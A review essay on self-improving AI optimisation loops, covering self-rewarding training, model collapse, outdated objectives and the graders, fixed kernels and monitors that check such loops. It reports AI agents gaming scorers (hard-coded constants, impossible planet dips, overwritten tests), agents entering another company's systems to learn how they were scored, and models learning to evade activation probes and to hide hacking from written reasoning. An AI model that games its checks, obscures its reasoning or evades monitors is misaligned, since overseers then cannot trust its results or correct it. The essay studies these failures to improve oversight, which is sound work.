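Knowing how a test works can help an agent do what its designers want or score well without doing the task. The finding is therefore evidence that the agents tried to find out how they were scored, even when that meant entering another company's systems, but it doesn't establish what they would have done with the knowledge. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

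### Counts without denominators

These cases don't show how often optimisers game their measures. Dharna and colleagues selected their 26 anecdotes because they were surprising, and they don't say how many ordinary runs there were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. That is enough to rule out a single freak event, but estimating the frequency would also require the number of runs.

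A few studies report how many cases they tested. For example, Poudel and colleagues examined four runs, and Pan and colleagues tested nine settings. But the four runs shared one gap in one evaluator, and Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be flawed. We can therefore infer little from either study about how often exploitation occurs in an optimisation loop whose designers have tried to close the gaps.

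The published cases could make gaming look more common than it is, because researchers rarely write papers about searches that went as planned. They could also make it look rarer, because people mostly catch the crude examples, such as a perfect score or a compressed model that matches an uncompressed one. If the faulty cache programs had kept 20% of the tokens instead of the permitted 12%, their scores might have looked like a modest, believable improvement.

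Developers could get a better estimate by also scoring the winner of every run on tasks that the search never used, and publishing the difference between the two scores even when it is small. Yu and colleagues did this for five methods. This check would miss any exploit that also works on the new tasks, such as the missing length check, which would have raised the score on any set of prompts. To find such exploits, someone has to look at what the winning program does.

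## How errors build up when a system judges its own progress

A loop can go wrong even when nothing in it exploits a flaw in the score. Each round builds on the last, so if a model trains on its own answers, mistakes from the first round become training data for the second. Many such loops are designed to avoid paying for human labels, so they have no outside check to correct those mistakes.

### Rewarding the most frequent answer

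*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to train a model on questions without supplied answers. In one common method, the model attempts each question several times (16 in the paper's main experiments), the software treats the most frequent answer as correct, and training makes that answer more likely. The training signal is the model's agreement with itself, which ranks lowest for reliability.

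If the most frequent answer is right, all the rewards are right. If it is wrong, two groups of attempts get the wrong reward. Let $p_m$ be the share of attempts that give the most frequent answer, and $p_t$ the share that give the true one. The first group earns a reward it shouldn't, and the second fails to earn one it should:

$$\text{share of wrong rewards} = p_m + p_t$$

The more often the model repeats a mistake, the more often training rewards that mistake. Tan and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. The model supplies both the answers and the standard for judging them, so the grader has the same blind spots as the model.

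Suppose, using invented numbers, that each round of training doubles the odds of the most frequent answer. On question A, the model starts out right 60% of the time. On question B, it starts out giving one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 10%. The average reward is the share of attempts that match the most frequent answer.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
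|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right answer | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| B: favourite wrong answer | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| B: right answer | 40% | 27% | 16% | 9% |
| Average reward | 55% | 71% | 83% | 91% |
| True accuracy | 50% | 51% | 51% | 51% |

The gain on A and the loss on B almost cancel out, though someone who saw only the reward would think that the model had nearly mastered both questions. With more rounds, the model would end up always right on A and always wrong on B. Over a large set of questions, its accuracy would approach the share for which its most frequent answer was right at the start. That share can be well above the model's initial accuracy, which helps to explain why the method often works, but under this simple rule the loop can't raise accuracy past it. A real model can do somewhat better or worse, because what it learns from one question also affects its answers to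 others.

The model also becomes less likely to find the right answer to B by trying repeatedly. Eight attempts include at least one right answer 98% of the time at the start and about 53% of the time after three rounds.

Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and tested it on six sets of problems.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
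|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Known correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Most frequent answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| A language model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Two models voting together | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Rewarding the most frequent answer raised accuracy by about seven points, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once fell by almost eight points. Using the judge instead left the model less accurate than before training.

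In a separate experiment on arithmetic, the team started from correct rewards and deliberately added errors. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. The errors in self-rewarding methods were mostly of this more damaging kind.

### Losing the rare cases

A model can also degrade when it trains on its own output without a grader. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one had written. They called the resulting decline model collapse.

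Rare things disappear first, for a simple reason. If something has probability $q$, the chance that it never appears in $M$ samples is

$$(1-q)^M.$$

If an unusual phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a passage, and a model writes 1,000 passages, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, a second model that learns only from those passages cannot recover it, and may lose something else when it writes text for its own successor.

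Errors can build up even when they are unbiased. Suppose one generation overestimates the variance by half and the next underestimates it by half. The errors average zero, but the variance falls to $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of its original value. Shumailov and colleagues prove that when each generation refits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples, the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

The language experiment used a model with 125 million parameters and text from Wikipedia. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The model trained on real text scored 34, and later generations were worse by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the models were tiny. The team also generated text by searching for likely continuations,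 which probably removed some rare wording by itself.

Later work disagrees about how much real data a loop needs:

- *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse follows when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the picture.
- *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that loops need more human data than earlier work had implied, and cites evidence that small fixed shares are not enough.
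- *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that performance held up with 10–20% synthetic data over one to three rounds, and got worse as the share rose to 50%.
- *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as preventing collapse. As a rough illustration, suppose a model's output always has 5% less variety than its training data, and that a share $g$ of each new training set is real. With $v_t$ as the variety of the data in round $t$, relative to real data,

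$$v_{t+1} = g + (1-g) \times 0.95\, v_t.$$

In this example, variety falls to zero with no real data. It settles at 17% of its original level with 1% real data, 69% with 10%, and 95% with 50%.

It is safer to add synthetic data to the real data than to replace the real data, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports this as one of the main remedies. It also lists warning signs that developers can monitor: common words become more probable, the text contains fewer distinct phrases, and performance on rare cases drops early. But *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing remedies assume that someone controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels. Separating real from synthetic text afterwards is hard because people often rely on misleading cues to spot AI writing, so it is much easier to store the original data before the loop starts.

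A loop with a good grader can also limit errors by discarding bad output before training on it. Nobody knows in general how little outside information is enough to keep errors from building up. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank this question first among the field's open problems.

### Rising and falling under a correct reward

Checking answers by running code prevents a model from rewarding itself for confident mistakes, but training can still fail. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 language models on programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a program that passed the tests and 0 for one that didn't. In a single long run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the tasks and the reward stayed the same. Success rates also rose and then fell in shorter runs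 with two model sizes and several random seeds.

Lin thinks that training first strengthens useful skills the model already has, then narrows the model to a few patterns that happened to earn rewards, until it loses its general programming ability. This fits the loss of variety in Tan and colleagues' results. But the main experiments tracked only the success rate, so they didn't measure the narrowing directly.

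The damage was hard to undo. A new run of 20 steps ended with a success rate of 81% when it started from the model at step 50, but zero when it started from the model at step 150. The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent the collapse. Lin suspects the penalty made recovery harder by keeping each new run close to the damaged model it started from.

Two other changes helped more. Lin ran chains of ten short training runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, each run continuing from the previous one. With the basic method, the average success rate at the end was 11.8%. It rose to 22.2% with a rule that carried forward the best version and stopped the next run soon after the step at which the last one had peaked. Switching to GRPO, the algorithm that POISE had started from, gave 20.7%, but the model still lost about 17 points between its peak and the end of each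 run. Combining the two changes gave 17.0%, because one of the three chains collapsed in its last run. These differences are uncertain, since each method had only three to five chains, and even the best average was below the 25% at which the long run had begun.

Stopping early also requires detecting the fall. Lin could detect it because the tests ran the code. In the worked example with questions A and B, the reward rose in every round, so the same rule would never have stopped the loop.

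### Ten rounds of self-criticism

A mistake can persist even when a model isn't being trained. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reread and revise their own answers to arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. The experiment consisted of 144 sequences of ten rounds each. Half of the sequences had no outside help, and the other half had one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or verifying a fact.

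DeVilling measured "informational change" mainly by edit distance, which is roughly the share of the text that differs from the previous version. In sequences without outside help, this change fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. It fell by 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. In the sequences with a check, it rose by 28% just afterwards, from 0.148 to 0.190.

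On the arithmetic and coding tasks, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly as the revisions got smaller. The models were therefore settling on answers without correcting them, rather than running out of mistakes to fix. This agrees with earlier evidence that language models rarely correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems. DeVilling told the models not to add new information except during the check, and that instruction alone would reduce the amount of change. A model that receives a new fact also has something new to write down. The paper reports that the text changed more after the check, but not that the answers became more accurate.

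### A sound loop with an outdated question

Chen and colleagues point out that self-confirming loops, collapse and shrinking variety all show up in numbers that a loop already records. For example, developers can see that rewards follow the model's confidence, or that its outputs are becoming more alike. Those numbers don't reveal what Chen and colleagues call frame lock-in, in which a loop keeps optimising for an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. This can happen even when the grader is accurate, the candidates are varied and training is stable.

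Suppose the news summariser's readers used to want a short version of each article. They now get that from their phones, so hardly anyone needs the summaries, and readers want to know which claims are new or disputed. Meanwhile, the rubric score rises from 0.71 to 0.85, human raters who apply the rubric agree with the grader, and tests on unseen articles confirm the gain. All of these results are correct, but they don't measure whether the summaries are still what readers need.

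Someone has to find out what readers want now, because more careful analysis of the loop's statistics can't show it. The loop's summaries, scores and test results could be identical whether or not readers still want summaries, and any statistic calculated from those records would then have the same value in both cases.

The argument is sound, but there is little direct evidence of how often this happens, so Chen and colleagues had to gather examples from scattered studies. In one, AI agents rediscovering physical laws in simulations reached the right answer while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted. In another, records of earlier failures helped later agents work faster but sometimes kept capable agents from trying a different approach. Agents in both studies got stuck in one way of thinking, but neither study shows an objective that had become outdated.

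A direct test would deliberately give systems outdated objectives and score them on whether they notice. Researchers could record, for instance, whether a system drops a line of work while its score is still rising, and whether later events justify the decision. Chen and colleagues believe such a benchmark could be built now, but none exists.

### A system that stopped trusting its metric

One system did detect a problem with its own metric and acted on it. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter language model, which is the stage after initial training on large amounts of text. The system worked for several weeks without human intervention. In each of four rounds, one agent repeated the standard training recipe to show how much results varied by chance, and seven others tried changes to the data or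 settings.

The system had two measures of progress, an internal development score and the model's score on the public leaderboard of an NVIDIA logic puzzle competition.

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents worked on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest. They raised its development score on these puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When the system instead gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the development score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score did not get worse. The system concluded that equations weren't holding the model back. For the fourth round, it told the agents to look for changes that might lower the development score while raising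 the leaderboard score. The final model placed eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, scoring 0.86 to the leader's 0.87.

Two experiments in opposite directions are good evidence that the development score had stopped being a useful guide. The episode therefore counts against the view that an automated loop will always follow a failing metric. However, people had given the system what it needed to avoid that. They had written rules it couldn't edit, which made the leaderboard the authority and told the system to judge the development score by its gap from the leaderboard score. An agent collected the leaderboard results at the end of each round. The system learned not to rely on the development score, but it had no reason to check whether the leaderboard was a good measure or whether logic puzzles were worth solving.

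The benefit of the new policy is also uncertain. The leaderboard score rose by only 0.01 in the last round, and nobody has repeated the campaign. The system used the leaderboard results to plan each round, although Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard held-out. The final score may therefore somewhat overstate how well the model would do on new puzzles.

### Who checks the check?

The leaderboard exposed the fault in the development score, but it is also a proxy and could have faults of its own. Any loop that judges itself faces this problem. A rising score is evidence of progress only if the metric tracks the target, and checking that requires another measurement, which also needs to be checked. The checks either go on forever, return to a measure already used, or stop at something unchecked. In philosophy, the same problem about justifying beliefs is called Agrippa's trilemma.

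Checking is still useful, even though the argument rules out certainty. Suppose a grader misses 20% of serious faults, and a second check also misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the faults get past both, but if they miss exactly the same faults, 20% still do. In practice, then, it matters where the sequence of checks stops and whether the last check makes different mistakes from the ones before it.

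One way to limit this drift is to test graders against an anchor, a fixed set of human labels or objective answers. If a system replaces its grader only when a challenger does better on the anchor, and it measures that performance exactly, its standard can't slip a little further each round. This protects only against faults that appear in the anchor's examples. The anchor can also become outdated as what people want changes. If raters become stricter after seeing new kinds of output, the old labels will still reflect their earlier standard.

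Where an experiment is possible, it is a stronger check, because a laboratory measurement doesn't depend on what a language model finds convincing. Experiments can catch protein designs that prediction software wrongly approved. Records of failed experiments are useful too. In one study that Ding cites, a model trained on laboratory records that included failures recommended conditions for making new materials that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that human experts chose. But a single automated laboratory can accumulate errors peculiar to its own equipment, so Ding proposes a network of laboratories that test one another's results. Even perfect measurements would show only whether a protein binds to its target, not whether that target was the right one to pursue.

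Comparing several metrics takes less effort, but their agreement is weak evidence if they share the same errors. For example, near-copies of one objective can outvote the other metrics. Tan and colleagues used two models, each trained on different questions, to set rewards together, which brought accuracy close to the level reached with known correct answers. Yet on questions where the joint majority was wrong, the average error in the reward was still about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement tends to be more informative. While the two scores in A-Evolve-Training rose together, both could have failed to reflect the same problem. Once they diverged, at least one had to be a poor guide, but the system still needed a rule for deciding which.

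Unlike the other checks, human judgement can cover the objective itself. People can decide that a question no longer matters even while every score is improving. But Yang and colleagues argue that as models approach human ability, human feedback may no longer be informative enough to improve the models further. They propose using automatic evaluation to guide the process instead, which again leaves open who checks the evaluation.

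People's judgement also depends on what they see. In ResearchArena, a test described by Chen and colleagues, coding agents carried out whole research projects. Automated reviewers who saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Those ratings proved too generous when reviewers could also examine the work behind the papers and people assessed the reviews. Similarly, an editor who receives only the summariser's weekly scores would have no more information than the loop does, and so no reason to suspect that readers had moved on.

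## Tests, fixed graders and human approval as checks on the loop

People who supervise an ordinary search can check the scoring code once and then follow the score. One check is not enough when the loop also edits its own optimiser or measures. Scores from before and after a change to the evaluator aren't comparable unless someone reruns the old candidates. If an agent wrote the evaluator, perhaps nobody has read the code that defines success.

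The loop also makes far too many changes for people to read. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Reading 20,000 programs at ten minutes each would take one person over a year and a half of full-time work. People therefore have to decide in advance what the loop is never allowed to edit and which results they will look at themselves.

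### A core that the agents can't edit

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent designed around those decisions. An independent researcher, Ganesan ran it in October 2026 on problems whose answers a program can check or compare with data, such as finding quantum circuits with fewer gates. The system has two parts:

- **The kernel**, which no agent can edit, contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the archive, the budget and the rules for accepting changes.
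- **The genome**, which agents may edit, contains the prompts, the tools, a collection of lessons from past runs, and the instructions of the meta agent that proposes edits to all of these.

Agents may edit anything they could have a good reason to change, unless editing it would let them change their own grade.

An agent produces each candidate solution, working for up to an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the kernel's code or the hidden data. When the agent finishes, the kernel runs the solution in a separate sandbox. The kernel also keeps its own record of the tools the agent used. This prevents the problem in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, where an agent could remove the markers that its evaluator looked for in the logs.

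The agents see only a public score. If a task has hidden data, such as extra test cases or later observations of a star, the result that counts is a private score on those data. But many of the tasks have no hidden data. When a program can check an answer exactly, the private score comes from running the same program again, so that score can't reveal a fault in the program.

### The acceptance rule and its one decision

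The meta agent can propose one limited edit to the genome at a time. It has to state its evidence and predict which tasks will improve, and the kernel uses it less often if its predictions keep failing. The kernel then applies four rules:

1. The edit may change at most 12 files, all of them in the genome.
2. The score may not fall by more than 0.03, an allowance for noise, on either the tasks used for development or a held-out set.
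3. The new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it.

The last rule treats a very large gain as a possible sign of a broken evaluator, which is sensible because exploits often produce implausibly high scores.

So far, the kernel has graded only one edit that the system wrote for itself. The edit consisted of four pieces of advice drawn from the notes of 16 runs, such as not to repeat searches covered in earlier notes. The edited version scored 0.944 on the development tasks, compared with 0.927 for the current one, and both scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. The kernel rejected the edit because it cost 2.02 times as much. Ganesan notes that the gain was within the noise, and that people would have to decide whether such a gain is worth double the cost. All of the system's discoveries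 came from the original genome, so there is no evidence yet that it improves itself. There is also little evidence that the rules would stop a harmful edit.

These figures also show some weaknesses in the rules. The score on the held-out tasks was already perfect, so it could fall but not rise. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an edit could add at most 0.073 to an average of 0.927. If the review rule applies to the average, no edit to that version could have triggered it. The noise allowance could also let small losses add up. If the kernel always compares a new version with the current one, ten accepted edits could lower the score by 0.3 in total without breaking the rule. The same could happen when the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaced its graders, and letting the original version compete again would limit the losses here too.

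### Four exploits of lenient scorers

The agents exploited the scoring programs four times, usually within one round.

| Task | What the agent submitted | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest model that adds ten-digit numbers | A "one-parameter" model, with four other parameters written into the code as constants | Count constants that act as parameters |
| Find a larger quantum code on seven qubits | An unconfirmed code that outscored a confirmed one because near-solutions earned partial credit | Give credit only very close to an exact solution |
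| Find planets from dips in the brightness of stars | Dips of 500–1,200%, and about 90 pairs of stars that eclipse each other | Add physical limits and tests for glitches |
| The same search after that repair | 240 single dips and 39 pairs of dips, which earned unlimited extra credit | Require at least three dips, and cap claims with fewer |

Some of these exploits are easy to recognise, since a planet can't block more than 100% of a star's light. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit themselves. One agent listed the constants as a risk when asked what a reviewer should look at. Another wrote in its notebook that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events and duo transits". Ganesan calls reading the notebooks a low-effort way to detect gaming, but this depends on agents continuing to write openly about what they do.

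In the main experiments, 39 of 104 runs beat the public score of the solution they started from. Eight of those gains came wholly or partly from flaws in a scoring program that Ganesan later repaired, so about one in five apparent improvements was doubtful.

Ganesan credits hidden data and tests of the scorers, rather than better prompts, with keeping the results trustworthy. The final program for judging planet claims accepted 47 of 60 known candidates from one catalogue, 30 of 49 known planets from another set of images, and none of 80 random fake claims. Such a test is worth running, but accepting none of 80 fakes is still compatible with a true acceptance rate of nearly 4%, and random fakes are probably easier to reject than claims that an agent has adapted to the scorer.

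### When agents write and audit the measure

In the main experiments, Ganesan wrote the scoring programs. The system also has an autonomous mode, in which a person supplies only a research goal:

1. A scout agent picks an open problem, writes a program to check solutions, and supplies at least four test cases with known outcomes.
2. The kernel runs the checking program on those cases. Valid solutions must get their stated values, and invalid ones must fail or score no better than the starting solution.
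3. An auditor agent confirms that the problem is still open and tries to build invalid solutions that pass. The kernel reruns each attempt, and if one succeeds, the task goes back to the scout.
4. The ordinary search runs on the task.
5. Another agent, which never sees the checking program, writes its own and tests the best solution. A final agent writes the report.

Ganesan ran this mode three times, for less than $10 per run, and every run tied the existing record. In the first run, the scout found a record of 215 for an error-correcting code, but the auditor found a public leaderboard that already listed 223. Without the audit, the system would probably have rediscovered a known code and reported it as new.

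The second run had a more serious fault. Its task was to find a smaller sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best known network for 31 numbers uses 180 comparisons. The kernel's formula gives the first number in the scout's range a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The scout wrote the range backwards, as "186 to 175", so larger networks got higher scores.

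| Network | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 comparisons | 0 | 1.00 |
| 180 comparisons (the record) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 179 comparisons (a new record) | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Every check missed this. The kernel had confirmed that the program calculated the right values, but not that better networks scored higher. The auditor built 23 invalid networks, and the program rejected them all. The auditor also used the intended formula to calculate the record's score as 0.545. The agent writing the report noticed that the actual figure was 0.4545 but did not identify why. The independent check confirmed that the final network sorted its inputs.

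The mistake could easily have hidden a new record. One agent found a network with 179 comparisons that failed on only one input pattern. If it had worked on every pattern, the loop would have ranked it below the network it came from. It would then have stayed in the archive unnoticed, because the final check and the report use only the highest-scoring solution. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task, but caught it before any agent started. People can catch such mistakes by scoring two valid solutions, one known to be better, and requiring the better one to score higher.

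These results come from one author's system, with a single model making all the proposals, one to three sessions per problem, and no repeated runs or ablations. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but did not search the logs for them systematically. Ganesan made the most useful changes to the harness, rewriting the list of search strategies after seeing agents return their starting solutions unchanged.

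### How mathematicians supervised AlphaEvolve

Experts can catch faults that automatic checks miss, though it takes them many attempts. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluation function, but the mathematicians repeatedly changed the ones they had given it. Making a change usually meant stopping a run and starting a new version, whereas in SAGA's co-pilot mode a scientist reviews objectives between rounds.

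Most participants began with a short description of the problem. An assistant turned it into a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function, and the participants corrected these after a quick test. They expected the first version to be wrong. They worked out what to ask for by looking at the results, much as people did in the study of criteria drift by Shankar and colleagues.

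One participant wanted to slice every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts through a high-dimensional space) as possible. Counting only complete solutions didn't show whether the search was getting closer. The participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, with a heavy penalty for each one missed. The participant warned that a 99% solution can look very different from a complete one. Partial credit often helps a search, but in the Infinity Machine it also let an unconfirmed quantum code outscore a confirmed one.

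The mathematicians judged progress by looking at the score chart, the mathematical objects the programs produced, and pictures of those objects, and rarely by reading the programs. A flat line on the chart could mean a run had broken, and very small gains could be rounding error. Sometimes they let a run continue after a good result to see whether a simpler solution would appear, or whether the first had been lucky.

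Reward hacking was common. One program created a new kind of list and redefined its length. The interface includes a critique agent that compares each setup with known patterns of reward hacking before the expensive search begins. The agent was good at spotting the common patterns that AlphaEvolve's developers had already seen, but new exploits still appeared during the searches. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The participants then had to find the loophole, change the evaluation function and run the search again.

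Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many exploits the critique agent caught or missed, or how many got past the mathematicians. The participants also had unusually good conditions, since they worked in their own fields, could ask AlphaEvolve's developers for help, and faced no strict limits on computation. Someone who couldn't recognise a suspicious mathematical object would probably catch fewer exploits.

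### A second agent that reviews every candidate

The critique agent inspects the setup once, so it can't catch an exploit that appears later. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that reviews every candidate program during the search. After a program gets its score, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Rejected programs can't become parents of new ones.

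The test task was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a 1-by-1 square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The reviewer rejected 7.8% of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs in one version of the system and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also consult a database of past attempts. It rejected none from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Without a reviewer, some of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs scored above 10 billion, although the best valid result is about 2.636.

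For this task, a little geometry would also expose such scores. The circles' areas add up to at most 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most $1/\pi$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \;\le\; \sqrt{26 \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88.$$

After the runs without a reviewer, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3. The stronger model's best remaining result was 2.63599, the same as its best with a reviewer. This simple limit was enough to find a good final answer here, but it would miss an invalid program that scored 2.7.

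Reviewing also uses tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs within the same token limit when a reviewer was present. The weaker model's best score without the database fell from 2.63586 to 2.62721, but each version was run only twice, so this could be chance.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but they tested only two models on one task. The rates also depend on the judgement of the reviewer model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, because nobody labelled the programs independently. This reviewer could have missed exploits that a stronger model disguised well.

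### A monitor prepared before the model changes

Another kind of monitor reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Developers usually train such a monitor on examples of the bad behaviour, so they have to wait until the model has produced some. In a self-improving loop, the behaviour could have influenced later versions by then.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared their monitor on an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights:

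1. They started with GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never exploited the tests in their coding environment.
2. A different language model wrote sample answers. Some used an exploit, some considered one but solved the problem honestly, and others never considered one.
3. The researchers ran these answers through GPT-OSS-20B and trained a small network to recognise exploitation from the model's activations.
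4. They froze this monitor and applied it to a later version of GPT-OSS-20B, which reinforcement learning had taught to exploit the tests.

Among 553 answers from the later version, the monitor flagged every answer labelled as an exploit and 14 others, ten of which contained passages related to exploits. Its token-level AUROC was 0.995, meaning that a random token from an exploit passage would score higher than a random ordinary token 99.5% of the time.

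Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the monitor to change the model's behaviour. When the monitor's score rose above 0.5, they adjusted the model's activations to lower it. On 64 problems, the share of answers with a detected exploit fell from 37.5% to zero. The number of honest solutions that passed the tests rose from 12 to 14, but more attempts ended without an answer.

This is good evidence that a monitor can keep working after a model changes, though it covers only one model, one environment and one round of training. The researchers also knew which exploits to expect, because the sample answers showed ways to cheat in that environment. A loop that rewrites its evaluator could create loopholes that nobody has written examples for.

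### Training against the monitor

Penalising a model whenever a monitor flags an exploit turns the monitor's score into a proxy that training optimises. The model can lower that score by giving up the exploit or by making the exploit harder to detect.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried two ways of using their monitor in training. The first, reward shaping, reduced the reward for answers that the monitor flagged. Exploits stayed rare for 720 training steps in all three runs, though a simpler monitor did about as well. The second put the monitor's score directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so each weight could be adjusted according to its effect on the score. By step 720, exploit answers that the monitor had previously caught no longer set it off when the researchers ran them through the new model. The text was the same, but the model represented it differently. After reward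 shaping, the monitor still detected nearly all of these answers.

Reward penalties aren't always safe, though. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming tasks where it could overwrite the tests. They penalised exploits detected by either a language-model judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. In most of these runs, the model still learned to exploit the tests. With the judge, more of the exploits came with reassuring text. For example, 29% had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. With the probe, the model first found exploits that the probe already missed, then shifted its internal representations as well.

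The monitors' accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well they worked. Wong and colleagues compared them with simulated monitors that used the correct labels but flipped a random 10% or 30% of them. The simulated monitors worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can't exploit random errors, but it can learn that a judge is more lenient when the code includes a friendly explanation. With 10% random errors, exploiting the tests had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more exploits but also made evasion more likely.

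The two studies used different models, tasks and monitors, so it isn't clear when a monitor remains effective under reward shaping. A developer who trains against one monitor should at least keep a second one out of training.

### When penalties reach written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a signal they can read directly, but training can ruin this signal too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the reasoning. During training, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose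 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, from 100 to 126, the silent ones would have increased from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by how often its reasoning mentioned hacking would have thought hacking was becoming less common. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

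Developers can apply such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of episodes. This was at least the company's second such incident.

A model may learn to obscure its reasoning even if training doesn't score that reasoning directly. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes how a penalty on the final answer alone can have this effect. Reasoning that looks safe makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. Two of the Infinity Machine's exploits were discovered through what agents wrote, one in a notebook and one in a final message. If training penalised agents for the exploits they described, such accounts could become less informative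 in the same way.

### Fixed evaluators and evolving ones

Ganesan keeps the scoring programs out of the agents' reach because the agents are strong enough to game any scorer they can read. Iacob and colleagues, who built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, argue that evaluators should improve during the search. Some tasks, such as writing papers, have no benchmark, and for others evaluation is slow or gives little information. Static benchmarks can also saturate or become easier to game.

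The two designs have more in common than this suggests. In the Red Queen system, agents can't edit the code that runs the scoring, and the meta-agent sees results only on the training data. The Infinity Machine's evaluators changed too, since Ganesan rewrote the planet-judging program four times. The main disagreement is over whether a person should review the results and approve each new grader, or whether the system can replace a grader itself when a new one does better on an anchor.

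A fixed evaluator keeps scores comparable, and people only have to read one version of it. But its faults remain until someone notices them, and two of Ganesan's scoring programs could be exploited for a full round. Evolving graders could in principle fix such faults sooner, but only if the anchor exposes them. The Red Queen anchor of human-written papers, for instance, couldn't show that a reviewer was lenient towards AI-written ones. In both systems, people had to notice a fault before they could correct it.

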